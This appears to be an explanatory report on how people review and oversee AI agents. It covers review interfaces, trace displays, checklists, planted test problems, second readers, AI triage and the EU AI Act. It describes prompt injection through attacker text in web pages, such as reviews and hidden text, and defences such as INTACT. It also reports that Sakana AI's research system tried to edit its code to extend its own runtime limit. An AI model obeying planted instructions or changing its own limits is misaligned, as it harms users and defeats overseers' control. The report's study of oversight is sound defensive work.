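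Giving an agent the same view as a person may also give it the same weaknesses. A reviewer is less likely to catch an agent's mistake if the same design would have fooled them too. *SusBench* (2025) tested agents on manipulative designs. When a pop-up advert had a close button that was hard to see, people and screenshot-based agents both had trouble, while agents using the Browser Use software coped much better. However, screenshot-based agents were better at avoiding adverts disguised as ordinary buttons, because they could see the word "Advertisement" above the button, while Browser Use gave its agents the button without that word.

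Displayed text can also contain instructions from an attacker, for example in a customer review. *What It Is, Not What It Says* (Iqbal, 2026) therefore limits the agent based on who wrote the text, not whether the page displays it. Its system, INTACT, records which party's software created or changed each part of a page. It then gives the model one element at a time, so the text of an advert can't affect what the model does with the shop's checkout button. The system asks the user before the agent acts on anything from an outside party.

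Reviewers too could use information about who wrote each part of a page, because the rendered page rarely shows it. Browsers do not reliably record it either. On 1,270 real pages, the browser's usual records attributed 58.7% of the elements added by outside parties to the site itself.

Iqbal then planted attacks on 1,091 pages. INTACT's planning stage let 12.8% of the attacks through, compared with 73.1% for an ordinary agent, and the separation disrupted 3.7% of tasks. With INTACT, the attacks that got through could only trigger a request for the user's consent. The final decision is then up to the user, and Claude Code users approve nearly all the permission prompts they see.

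### Fading less important words

None of these methods makes a reviewer look at the right sentence. Grammar-Preserving Text Saliency Modulation (GP-TSM) tries to guide readers by showing the core of each sentence in black and the details in lighter greys. To separate the two, a language model shortens each sentence in several stages, keeping it grammatical each time. Even the palest words remain legible in case the model cut something important.

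*Why Do Skimmers Perform Better with Grammar-Preserving Text Saliency Modulation (GP-TSM)?* (2024) tested the display with 24 college students. They read three passages from a graduate admissions test, some in ordinary text and some with fading, while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. They saw one paragraph at a time and had no time limit. The table compares the darkest and palest words with the same words in ordinary text.

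| Words | Time per word with fading | Time per word in ordinary text | Skipped with fading | Skipped in ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darkest | 304 ms | 291 ms | 25% | 30% |
| Palest | 184 ms | 289 ms | 44% | 28% |

Fading mostly reduced the time students spent on the pale words and added little to the time they spent on the dark ones. The trend in reading time was statistically significant, but the trend in skipping fell just short. Some students still looked at pale words such as "however" and at the beginnings and ends of faded paragraphs.

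Students found the faded text less mentally demanding. With it, they answered an average of 0.71 out of 2 questions correctly, compared with 0.62 for ordinary text, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They rated their own success slightly lower with fading (4.25 out of 7, compared with 4.79). Despite the paper's title, this experiment does not establish that fading improves understanding. It also doesn't separate questions about faded words from the others, so it can't show whether students missed details that the software had faded, which is the main risk for a reviewer.

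For instance, software might shorten "This rate is refundable until Friday for members" to "This rate is refundable". The short version is grammatical but wrong for most guests. A hurried reviewer who reads only the dark words would approve the booking.

### Redesigning the record of an agent's steps

Many products show reviewers a trace, the record of an agent's steps and stated reasons. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues ran three studies of how well people find errors with different versions of the trace. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm who had used agents before.

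The first study used the ordinary trace in Magentic-UI, a system that lets people edit an agent's plan, take over its browser and approve its actions. The trace lists the plan, each action and summaries of the actions, next to screenshots. Participants ran three tasks at the same time, and 16 of the 31 completed attempts ended with a wrong result. One task compared an aquarium's annual passes with its day tickets. In six runs, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Only three of the six participants noticed, and none of those three reached the right answer. In another task, the trace listed three items in a food order and a participant believed it, although only two had been added in the browser.

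Participants found the trace long and repetitive, so the researchers designed three shorter displays for the second study:

- a flowchart of the agent's main steps
- a short text about the answer and how the agent reached it, with links to screenshots (Citation)
- a checklist of what the task required, with a list of assumptions the agent had made (Specification)

Participants judged whether finished answers were correct and could open the full trace. Each display came with two wrong answers and one correct one.

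| Display | Wrong answers caught | Correct answers accepted | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 | 11 of 12 | 391 seconds |
| Citation | 12 of 23 | 10 of 12 | 390 seconds |
| Specification | 15 of 23 | 12 of 12 | 525 seconds |

People did best with the Specification display but also took the longest with it. Each display had its own tasks, so task difficulty may explain some of the difference. People who accepted a wrong answer often said they did so because the agent's process seemed reasonable. The flowchart may have encouraged this, since it shows a sensible sequence of steps and hides mistakes within them.

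For the third study, the researchers added the requirements and assumptions to the full trace. A green tick marked each requirement the agent had met, a yellow question mark marked those whose status was unknown, and a red cross marked those the evidence contradicted. Clicking a mark led to the relevant text and a highlighted part of a screenshot. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this display and four with the ordinary trace, with about five minutes per answer. Half of the answers were wrong.

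| Measure | Ordinary trace | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Correct answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average time when catching a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer (out of 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

The paper reports overall accuracy of 73% and 77%, and the counts in the first two rows follow from its averages. People caught the same number of wrong answers with the ordinary trace as with the new interface, so the small gain in accuracy came entirely from accepting two more correct answers.

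The researchers measured differences with Hedges' g, which divides the gap between two averages by the typical spread of the scores and corrects for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. For confidence in wrongly accepted answers, the gap is 1.18 points and the typical spread is about 1.35, so g is 0.87 before the correction and 0.85 after it. The plausible range is 0.01 to 1.88, so the size of the increase is very uncertain. The time saved when catching errors is even less certain, because its g of −0.65 has a plausible range of −1.54 to 0.12, which includes no difference.

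Participants could browse the web freely, and many redid the task themselves. Several said they would not make that effort in everyday use, so the study may have understated the difference between the two displays.

### When marks help and when they mislead

In the third study, some participants did benefit from the highlights. One had struggled to find a small detail on a crowded screenshot without them, and another thought they might have missed something if it had not been highlighted.

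The green ticks can mislead because the researchers, who added them by hand, based them on the agent's own account. If the trace wrongly showed a requirement as met, that requirement got a tick. The researchers suspect that these ticks contributed to the false confidence. In the second study, some people also accepted wrong answers because they could see supporting evidence, even though they had not opened all the screenshots.

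Software could instead mark the passages that influenced an agent's action, using attribution methods that researchers have tested on language models. But those methods get less accurate as texts get longer, and a highly influential passage may still be false. If an agent relied on last year's opening hours, a correct mark would point the reviewer to those hours without showing that they are out of date.

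Marks can also draw attention away from everything else. Radiologists who use software that marks suspicious spots on scans may search the unmarked areas less carefully.

A simple calculation shows the trade-off. Suppose a reviewer has a 25% chance of looking at a problem on an unmarked page. On a page with marks, the chance is 90% if the software has marked the problem and 15% if it has marked other things instead. If the software marks a share q of all problems, the average chance is:

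**P(look) = 0.9q + 0.15(1 − q)**

With these invented numbers, marks increase the average chance if the software marks more than about 13% of problems. If it marks 60%, the average is 60%. But the marks make the reviewer less likely to look at the problems the software misses, and an attacker would try to create problems of that kind.

Warnings about unusual characters may be more reliable because they don't require the software to judge what matters. WebFovea describes sites that store prices and other figures as rare characters, which only the site's own font displays as digits. Its tool replaces each one with a question mark and reports how many it found. On one site, these characters made up only 3.5% of a line but contained the value the agent needed. A review screen could show a person the same warning. Warnings about changed text need more care, because headlines, adverts and timestamps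 change all the time.

The wording of a warning can also affect how much attention it takes. *Towards Gaze-Informed AI Disclosure Interfaces* (2026) tested labels that told readers a news article had been written with AI's help. One-line labels led to longer fixations and more eye movements, while detailed labels did not add to readers' burden. The researchers think a short label alerts readers without telling them enough. If the same holds for reviewers, the label "This page contains hidden text" may take more of their attention than one that also shows the text and where it came from.

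### What a test of a review screen has to measure

To test a review screen, researchers should plant known problems in what the agent reads and count how many the reviewers catch. Some of these should be problems the software fails to mark. Researchers should also count false alarms, because a reviewer who rejects everything will catch every problem. Reviewers' speed and confidence are poor substitutes for these counts, since both can improve even if reviewers catch no more problems than before.

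The test also needs far more cases than the trace studies had. With 24 wrong answers per display, the catch rates of two equally good displays could easily differ by 15 percentage points by chance. The third study therefore can't rule out that the new display makes people better or worse at finding errors.

No design described here has passed such a test. Murray and Iqbal tested their software without human reviewers, and the GP-TSM study measured reading comprehension. Only the trace studies counted catches and false alarms, but the wrong answers in those studies came from the agent's own mistakes, not from problems researchers had planted in its input. Filters that remove undisplayed text are easier to test because researchers can count the attacks blocked and the tasks disrupted without a reviewer.

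## Can review procedures catch what single readers miss?

Even with a better screen, a single person is still reading the page. Organisations can also change the review procedure: what they ask the reviewer to look for, how they order the material, who reads it again, and how often they request approval. Software companies, airports and cancer-screening programmes have long used such procedures, and researchers have tested some of them on far more people than any display for overseeing agents.

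### Telling reviewers what to look for

The easiest part of a review procedure to change is the instructions. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) asked 150 people, most of them software engineers, to review code with two security flaws. One was an error message that exposed personal data, and the other was the use of MD5, an outdated algorithm, to protect passwords.

| Instructions | Found the exposed data | Found the weak algorithm |
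|---|---|---|
| Ordinary review | 1 of 33 (3%) | 7 of 33 (21%) |
| Look for security problems | 19 of 41 (46%) | 25 of 41 (61%) |
| The same, with a general security checklist | 16 of 35 (46%) | 20 of 35 (57%) |
| The same, with a checklist tailored to this code | 19 of 41 (46%) | 28 of 41 (68%) |

Telling people to look for security problems made a large difference. Giving them a checklist as well made no statistically significant further difference, even when the researchers cut the list down to items that mattered for this code. Some participants didn't know enough. One with a checklist considered MD5 and decided that "it was a good choice". An instruction can make reviewers more likely to look at a problem, but it can't help them recognise something they have never learned about.

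Some evidence suggests that a narrow instruction does not make reviewers overlook everything else. *First Come First Served* (Fregnan, Braz and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier experiment in which reviewers saw a comment about one kind of bug. Those reviewers did not miss more bugs of other kinds, and the comment reminded them of a kind they seldom looked for.

An approval request for a hotel booking could therefore ask the reviewer whether the page restricts cancellation, as well as whether to go ahead. This works only for problems that a designer can name in advance. The people in Braz and colleagues' experiment knew what kind of flaw to expect, but an agent's reviewer often doesn't.

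### Giving readers different roles

*An Internally Replicated Quasi-experimental Comparison of Checklist and Perspective-based Reading* (Laitenberger, El Emam and Harbich, 1999) describes other weaknesses of checklists. People usually base them on past defects, so they leave out new kinds. Many are too long and don't explain how to answer their questions. Checklists also make every reader check everything.

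An alternative to checklists gives each reader a role and a task. One person reads the code as an analyst and another as a tester, and each has to produce something while reading, such as a diagram of how the functions connect or a set of test cases. Sixty professional developers at Bosch Telecom tried both methods on different pieces of code in three studies. Pairs with roles found more distinct defects than pairs with checklists, and needed less effort per defect.

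Later work casts doubt on this result. Regnell, Runeson and Thelin (2000), in *Are the perspectives really different?*, had 30 students read a requirements document as a user, a tester or a designer, and found no significant difference in which defects the three groups caught. Ciolkowski (2009), in *What do we know about perspective-based reading?*, combined the available experiments and found no clear benefit from assigning roles. On requirements documents, teams with roles did better than teams without a method but worse than teams with checklists. He also found strong signs that researchers' preferences had influenced the results.

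Calling one reviewer "the security person" and another "the customer" may not be enough to make them notice different things. If roles do help, it may be because reviewers have to do something with the text. For example, a reviewer who must write down the cancellation deadline has to find it first.

### The order in which people see the material

Most code-review tools list changed files alphabetically. Fregnan and colleagues tested whether the order matters by giving 106 people five files to review, with one bug in the first file and a different bug in the last. About half the participants got the first and last files swapped.

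When the file with an unchecked special case came first, 34 of 56 people (61%) found the bug, compared with 18 of 50 (36%) when it came last. For the other bug, the rates were 52% and 43%, a difference that could be due to chance. Participants had the first file on screen for an average of 8.6 minutes and the last for 6.1. About three-quarters of them believed that a bug's position had not affected whether they found it.

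The effect looks smaller in everyday work. In *Does Order Matter?*, Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026) analysed 330,343 sets of code changes from 182 projects and found that developers later had to correct 56.7% of files in first position and 61.5% of those in thirtieth. Even this small rise may have other causes, since only very large changes have a thirtieth file, and alphabetical order tends to put certain kinds of file last.

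Rahman and colleagues also found that each extra file reduced the odds of a given file receiving any comment by about 8.7%, but files with more comments were no less likely to need correction later. *Not One to Rule Them All* (2025) describes an evaluation in which 29 expert reviewers wrote 23% more comments when software put the files most in need of attention first. Given the finding about later corrections, those extra comments do not necessarily mean that the reviewers missed fewer defects.

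Changing the order in which reviewers see pages takes almost no effort, so it is still worth doing. A review screen could start with the page the agent based its decision on, rather than the page it opened first.

### Planting test problems

Airport screeners hardly ever see a real bomb, which makes them more likely to miss one (the prevalence effect). Many airports therefore use threat image projection, software that adds a stored X-ray image of a weapon or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, explain that many countries require this and that airports also use it to identify screeners who miss too many threats.

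Planting threats may not make them common enough to restore people's attention. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reviews experiments in which people found fewer targets when 2% of images contained one than when 50% did. An airport that planted a threat in one bag out of fifty would only reach that 2% rate. Riz à Porta and colleagues report that some planted images look unrealistic, which could make the method less effective. They had screeners judge the images, so their study doesn't show how much planting improves the detection of real threats.

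Oversight software could occasionally insert a false condition, such as a non-refundable rate, into the reviewer's copy of a page. If the reviewer approved the booking anyway, the software would reveal the test and ask them to look again. The agent must never receive the planted text, and the software must remove it before anyone relies on the page.

By planting problems for reviewers to find, an organisation would at least learn how much they miss, though slowly. If a reviewer catches 13 of 20 planted problems, the best estimate of their catch rate is 65%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 43% to 82%. Anthropic's study with paid testers measured how much they missed, but it did not test whether people improve when they know that such tests happen regularly.

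### Why a second reader may add little

Many breast-screening programmes have two radiologists read each mammogram. A second reader also seems likely to help in the earlier hotel example, where one reviewer had a 13.5% chance of catching the problem. If two reviewers read independently, the chance that both miss it is 0.865 × 0.865, or 0.748, so the chance that at least one catches it is about 25%.

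That calculation assumes that all problems are equally hard. Suppose instead that everyone catches 13.5% of problems and nobody ever catches the others. One reader then catches 13.5% overall, and so do two readers, or ten. For cases in between, the formula is:

**P(at least one catch) = 1 − (1 − p)² − V**

Here p is the average chance that one reader catches a problem, and V is the variance of that chance across problems. V is zero if all problems are equally hard to catch. At its largest, V is 0.135 × 0.865, or 0.117, which lowers the result from 25.2% to 13.5%.

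| How difficult the problems are | One reader | Two readers |
|---|---|---|
| Each has a 13.5% chance of a catch | 13.5% | 25.2% |
| 27% have a 50% chance, the others none | 13.5% | 20.3% |
| 15% have a 90% chance, the others none | 13.5% | 14.9% |
| 13.5% are certain catches, the others impossible | 13.5% | 13.5% |

Real reviews probably fall between these extremes. Laitenberger and colleagues cite an experiment on code inspection in which two readers did significantly better than one, but four did little better than two. Two radiologists also leave many cancers undetected. In the Swedish MASAI trial, standard double reading found 73.8% of cancers, and the rest were found only between screenings or within two years of the last one. Some of those may not have been visible on the mammogram, in which case more readers would not have helped.

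Undisplayed text on a web page is the clearest example of a problem that every reviewer can miss. If two reviewers look at the rendered page, neither will see the text. The second reviewer should therefore read something else, such as the agent's input as plain text.

Suppose that half of all problems are in displayed text and half in undisplayed text, and that a reviewer of the rendered page catches 20% of the displayed problems. Two such reviewers, reading independently, catch 36% of the displayed problems and none of the undisplayed ones, or 18% overall. Now suppose the second reviewer reads plain text instead. Without the page's layout, this reviewer catches only 10% of the displayed problems, but also catches 20% of the undisplayed ones. Together the two reviewers catch 28% of the displayed problems and 20% of the undisplayed ones, or 24% overall. The numbers are invented, but they show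 that a second reviewer who is worse at finding displayed problems can still add more than another reviewer of the rendered page.

Two reviewers could also read the material in opposite orders. Given the detection rates for the bug that depended on position, the chance that at least one reviewer finds it is 59% if both read its file last, 75% if one reads it first and the other last, and 85% if both read it first. Opposite orders therefore mainly help with files that both reviewers would otherwise read last.

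The second reader should not see the first reader's verdict, because people tend to agree with a decision they have already seen. The two can work separately and combine their lists of defects without a long meeting, since Laitenberger and colleagues found that pairs discovered very few additional defects by discussing the code.

### Letting software decide where people look

Having two people read every page is expensive. An organisation can save effort by having software read everything and direct people to the parts that need human review. The best test of this approach is MASAI, a mammography trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading. Its final results appeared in January 2026.

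AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* reports that the software gave each mammogram in the AI group a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists also used the software to help detect cancers. The table gives the results from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, by Gommers, Hernström and colleagues.

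| Measure | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers diagnosed after screening had missed them, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial mainly aimed to show that AI support did not raise the rate of missed cancers by more than 20%. It succeeded, since the rate with AI support was 0.88 times the rate without it, with a plausible range of 0.65 to 1.18. AusDoc's headline overstates this result, because the range includes no difference and a small increase. The improvement in the share of cancers found is less likely to be due to chance. According to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, the new procedure also reduced the radiologists' reading work by 44%.

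A radiologist still looked at every mammogram in MASAI, so the trial supports using software to decide where to add a second reader. It doesn't show that people can safely leave the low-scoring cases unread, which is what many reviewers of agents would want to do. In the earlier example of twenty hotel pages, reading only the 5% of the text that software selected would cut the reading time from 80 minutes to four, but leave the other 95% unread.

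### When the text is written to mislead

Someone who writes a web page for agents can test many wordings on a model and publish one that it overlooks, whereas tumours do not change their appearance to evade detection software. The passage could also contain an instruction to the model, such as to describe the page as harmless. A good score on ordinary pages would then be weak evidence of performance on an attacker's pages.

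Some screening errors come to light when women later receive a diagnosis. But the user of a shopping agent may never learn that a page biased the agent's recommendation, so the organisation may not find out how much its software fails to select.

The machine reader may also make the same errors as the agent. Suppose it selects 80% of the passages that contain a problem, and a reviewer catches 60% of the problems they receive. Together they catch 48% of the problems (0.8 × 0.6). But the reviewer is needed mainly for passages that misled the agent, and these may also mislead the machine reader if it runs on the same model. If it selects only 30% of those passages, the share caught falls to 18%. A designer who tested the machine reader on all problems, rather than on those that mislead the agent, would expect a catch rate more than twice the actual one.

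Several precautions could help, though none of the studies described here tested them together. The machine reader could run on a model from another company, which may make different mistakes. It could copy passages word for word, since a summary gives an attacker another chance to distort the content. Fixed rules could ensure that people always see certain items, such as the price, the cancellation terms and any sentence that mentions an AI system but isn't displayed on the page. The reviewer could also check a few randomly chosen passages that the software did not select, to see what it leaves out.

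### Asking for fewer approvals

Many agents ask reviewers about nearly everything, and reviewers may tire of this, as Anthropic's testers perhaps did. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a July report for the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh (2026) recommend interrupting people only at carefully chosen points. Reviewers can't realistically read every message agents write, either. In one example the report cites, five agents exchanged 90 messages to find out which two US presidents' birthplaces are farthest apart, and a person would need about half an hour to read the 7,230 words.

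A simple rule is to request a review when the loss it is expected to prevent is worth more than the reviewer's time. Suppose that one purchase in 1,000 is wrong, that a wrong one costs €500, and that the reviewer catches 60% of these mistakes. Each review saves an average of €0.30. If it takes 30 seconds and the reviewer's time costs €20 an hour, the review costs €0.17, so it is worthwhile. For a €50 purchase, it saves only €0.03, which is less than it costs.

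This rule's weakness is that software has to estimate the risk before the reviewer sees anything. In the approval game, players most often missed a command that looked routine, and software that judged commands by appearance might not have asked about it.

Limits on an agent's actions do not depend on anyone noticing a malicious instruction. For example, once an agent has opened an outside web page, its software could block it from sending email until the user approves the exact message and recipient. An instruction on the page could still distort the agent's summary, but it could not make the agent forward private messages without the user's approval. The evidence for such limits comes mainly from tests without human reviewers, such as Iqbal's.

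The limits don't help when the harmful action is the kind of action the user requested. An agent that books hotels must be able to book one after reading hotel pages, and it may book the wrong one. Strict limits can also bring back the constant requests they were supposed to replace.

An agent must not be able to change its own limits. Passi and Singh report that in 2024 the company Sakana AI tested a system for automating research and limited how long its experiments could run. When experiments took too long, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster.

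### Auditing a few tasks in depth

An organisation can pick a few finished tasks at random and examine them thoroughly instead of glancing at every one. The auditor gets the agent's complete input, a record of its actions and enough time to work out how it reached the result.

Passi and Singh describe a biology laboratory where researchers were testing agents. One agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. It was supposed to calculate an average for each fly and then average those figures across the group, but it used a single fly to represent them all. That fly happened to be close to the group's average, so the answer was within the permitted margin. The researchers discovered the mistake only when they examined how the agent had produced the answer. With a different fly, the same method could have given a badly wrong answer.

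Random audits are good at finding problems that keep recurring. Suppose that an organisation audits 5% of tasks and an audit detects 80% of the faults it encounters. Each faulty task then has a 4% chance of discovery. If the same fault affects 20 tasks, the chance of discovering it at least once is:

**1 − (1 − 0.04)²⁰ = 56%**

Random audits will probably miss a fault that occurs only once, and they can't undo a payment, so they can't replace approval for costly or irreversible actions. However, because the tasks are chosen at random, nobody can predict which ones will escape inspection, and reviewers can use the results to estimate how often the agent goes wrong.

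Audits also need good records. Passi and Singh warn against relying on the agent's own explanation, which may be incomplete or wrong. They also describe how a knowledgeable person can check work quickly. One researcher plotted the movements of a fly's left and right legs, which should alternate when it walks. If they didn't, there was an error earlier in the analysis. But the plot could still look plausible when an agent had shifted every label by one video frame. Such checks help reviewers choose what to examine, but they can't replace the examination.

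### The case against relying on human review

Critics object that review procedures can make an organisation look careful without giving reviewers a real chance to prevent harm. Passi and Singh argue that a reviewer needs to know what the agent can do, see what it is doing, control it and intervene in time. In the products they observed, developers mostly provided ways to intervene, such as a pause button, and neglected the knowledge and visibility a person needs to decide when to intervene. If something goes wrong, the reviewer may become what the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", someone blamed for a failure that others caused.

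Passi and Singh point out that people may find a reliable agent harder to supervise, because they become complacent when it is nearly always right. Mitchell and colleagues argue that prolonged oversight makes people worse at it, because reviewers who seldom do the work themselves lose the skills they need to recognise a mistake. But much of their evidence comes from other uses of automation and AI, so it doesn't establish how quickly this happens to people who supervise agents.

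Neither group concludes that organisations should stop using human reviewers. Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating people, training them to recognise fatigue and giving them work that maintains their skills. Passi and Singh want reviewers to have dedicated time, training and subject knowledge, and the authority to stop an agent, withdraw its access or have a task repeated. They hold the companies that build and deploy agents responsible for making this possible.

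The strongest argument that human review can work is that reviewers do better when they have time and authority. The radiologists in MASAI had training, a defined task and the authority to act on what they saw, and the developers in Braz and colleagues' experiment found many more flaws once they knew what to look for. The people who did worst in the studies of agents were usually trying to get something else done. But Passi and Singh's evidence comes from observations and interviews, and nobody appears to have compared reviewers who have time and authority with reviewers who don't on the same agent tasks.

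### What the EU AI Act requires

*Article 14* of the EU's AI Act, as published by the European Commission, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The provider must also enable them to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's recommendations.

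For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance, the law also requires at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority to separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. There are some exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum. The law doesn't require the two people to examine different material, so they may still make the same mistake.

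The article sets no minimum for how many errors reviewers must catch. *Automation bias in the AI Act* also criticises the article's focus on providers, because how much people rely on a system depends on the circumstances in which they use it as well as on its design. For example, a warning about automation bias does little to help a reviewer who has ten seconds per decision.

These rules do not apply yet. Under the amended text on EUR-Lex, which the EU adopted in July 2026, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk systems connected with products covered by the EU safety laws in Annex I.
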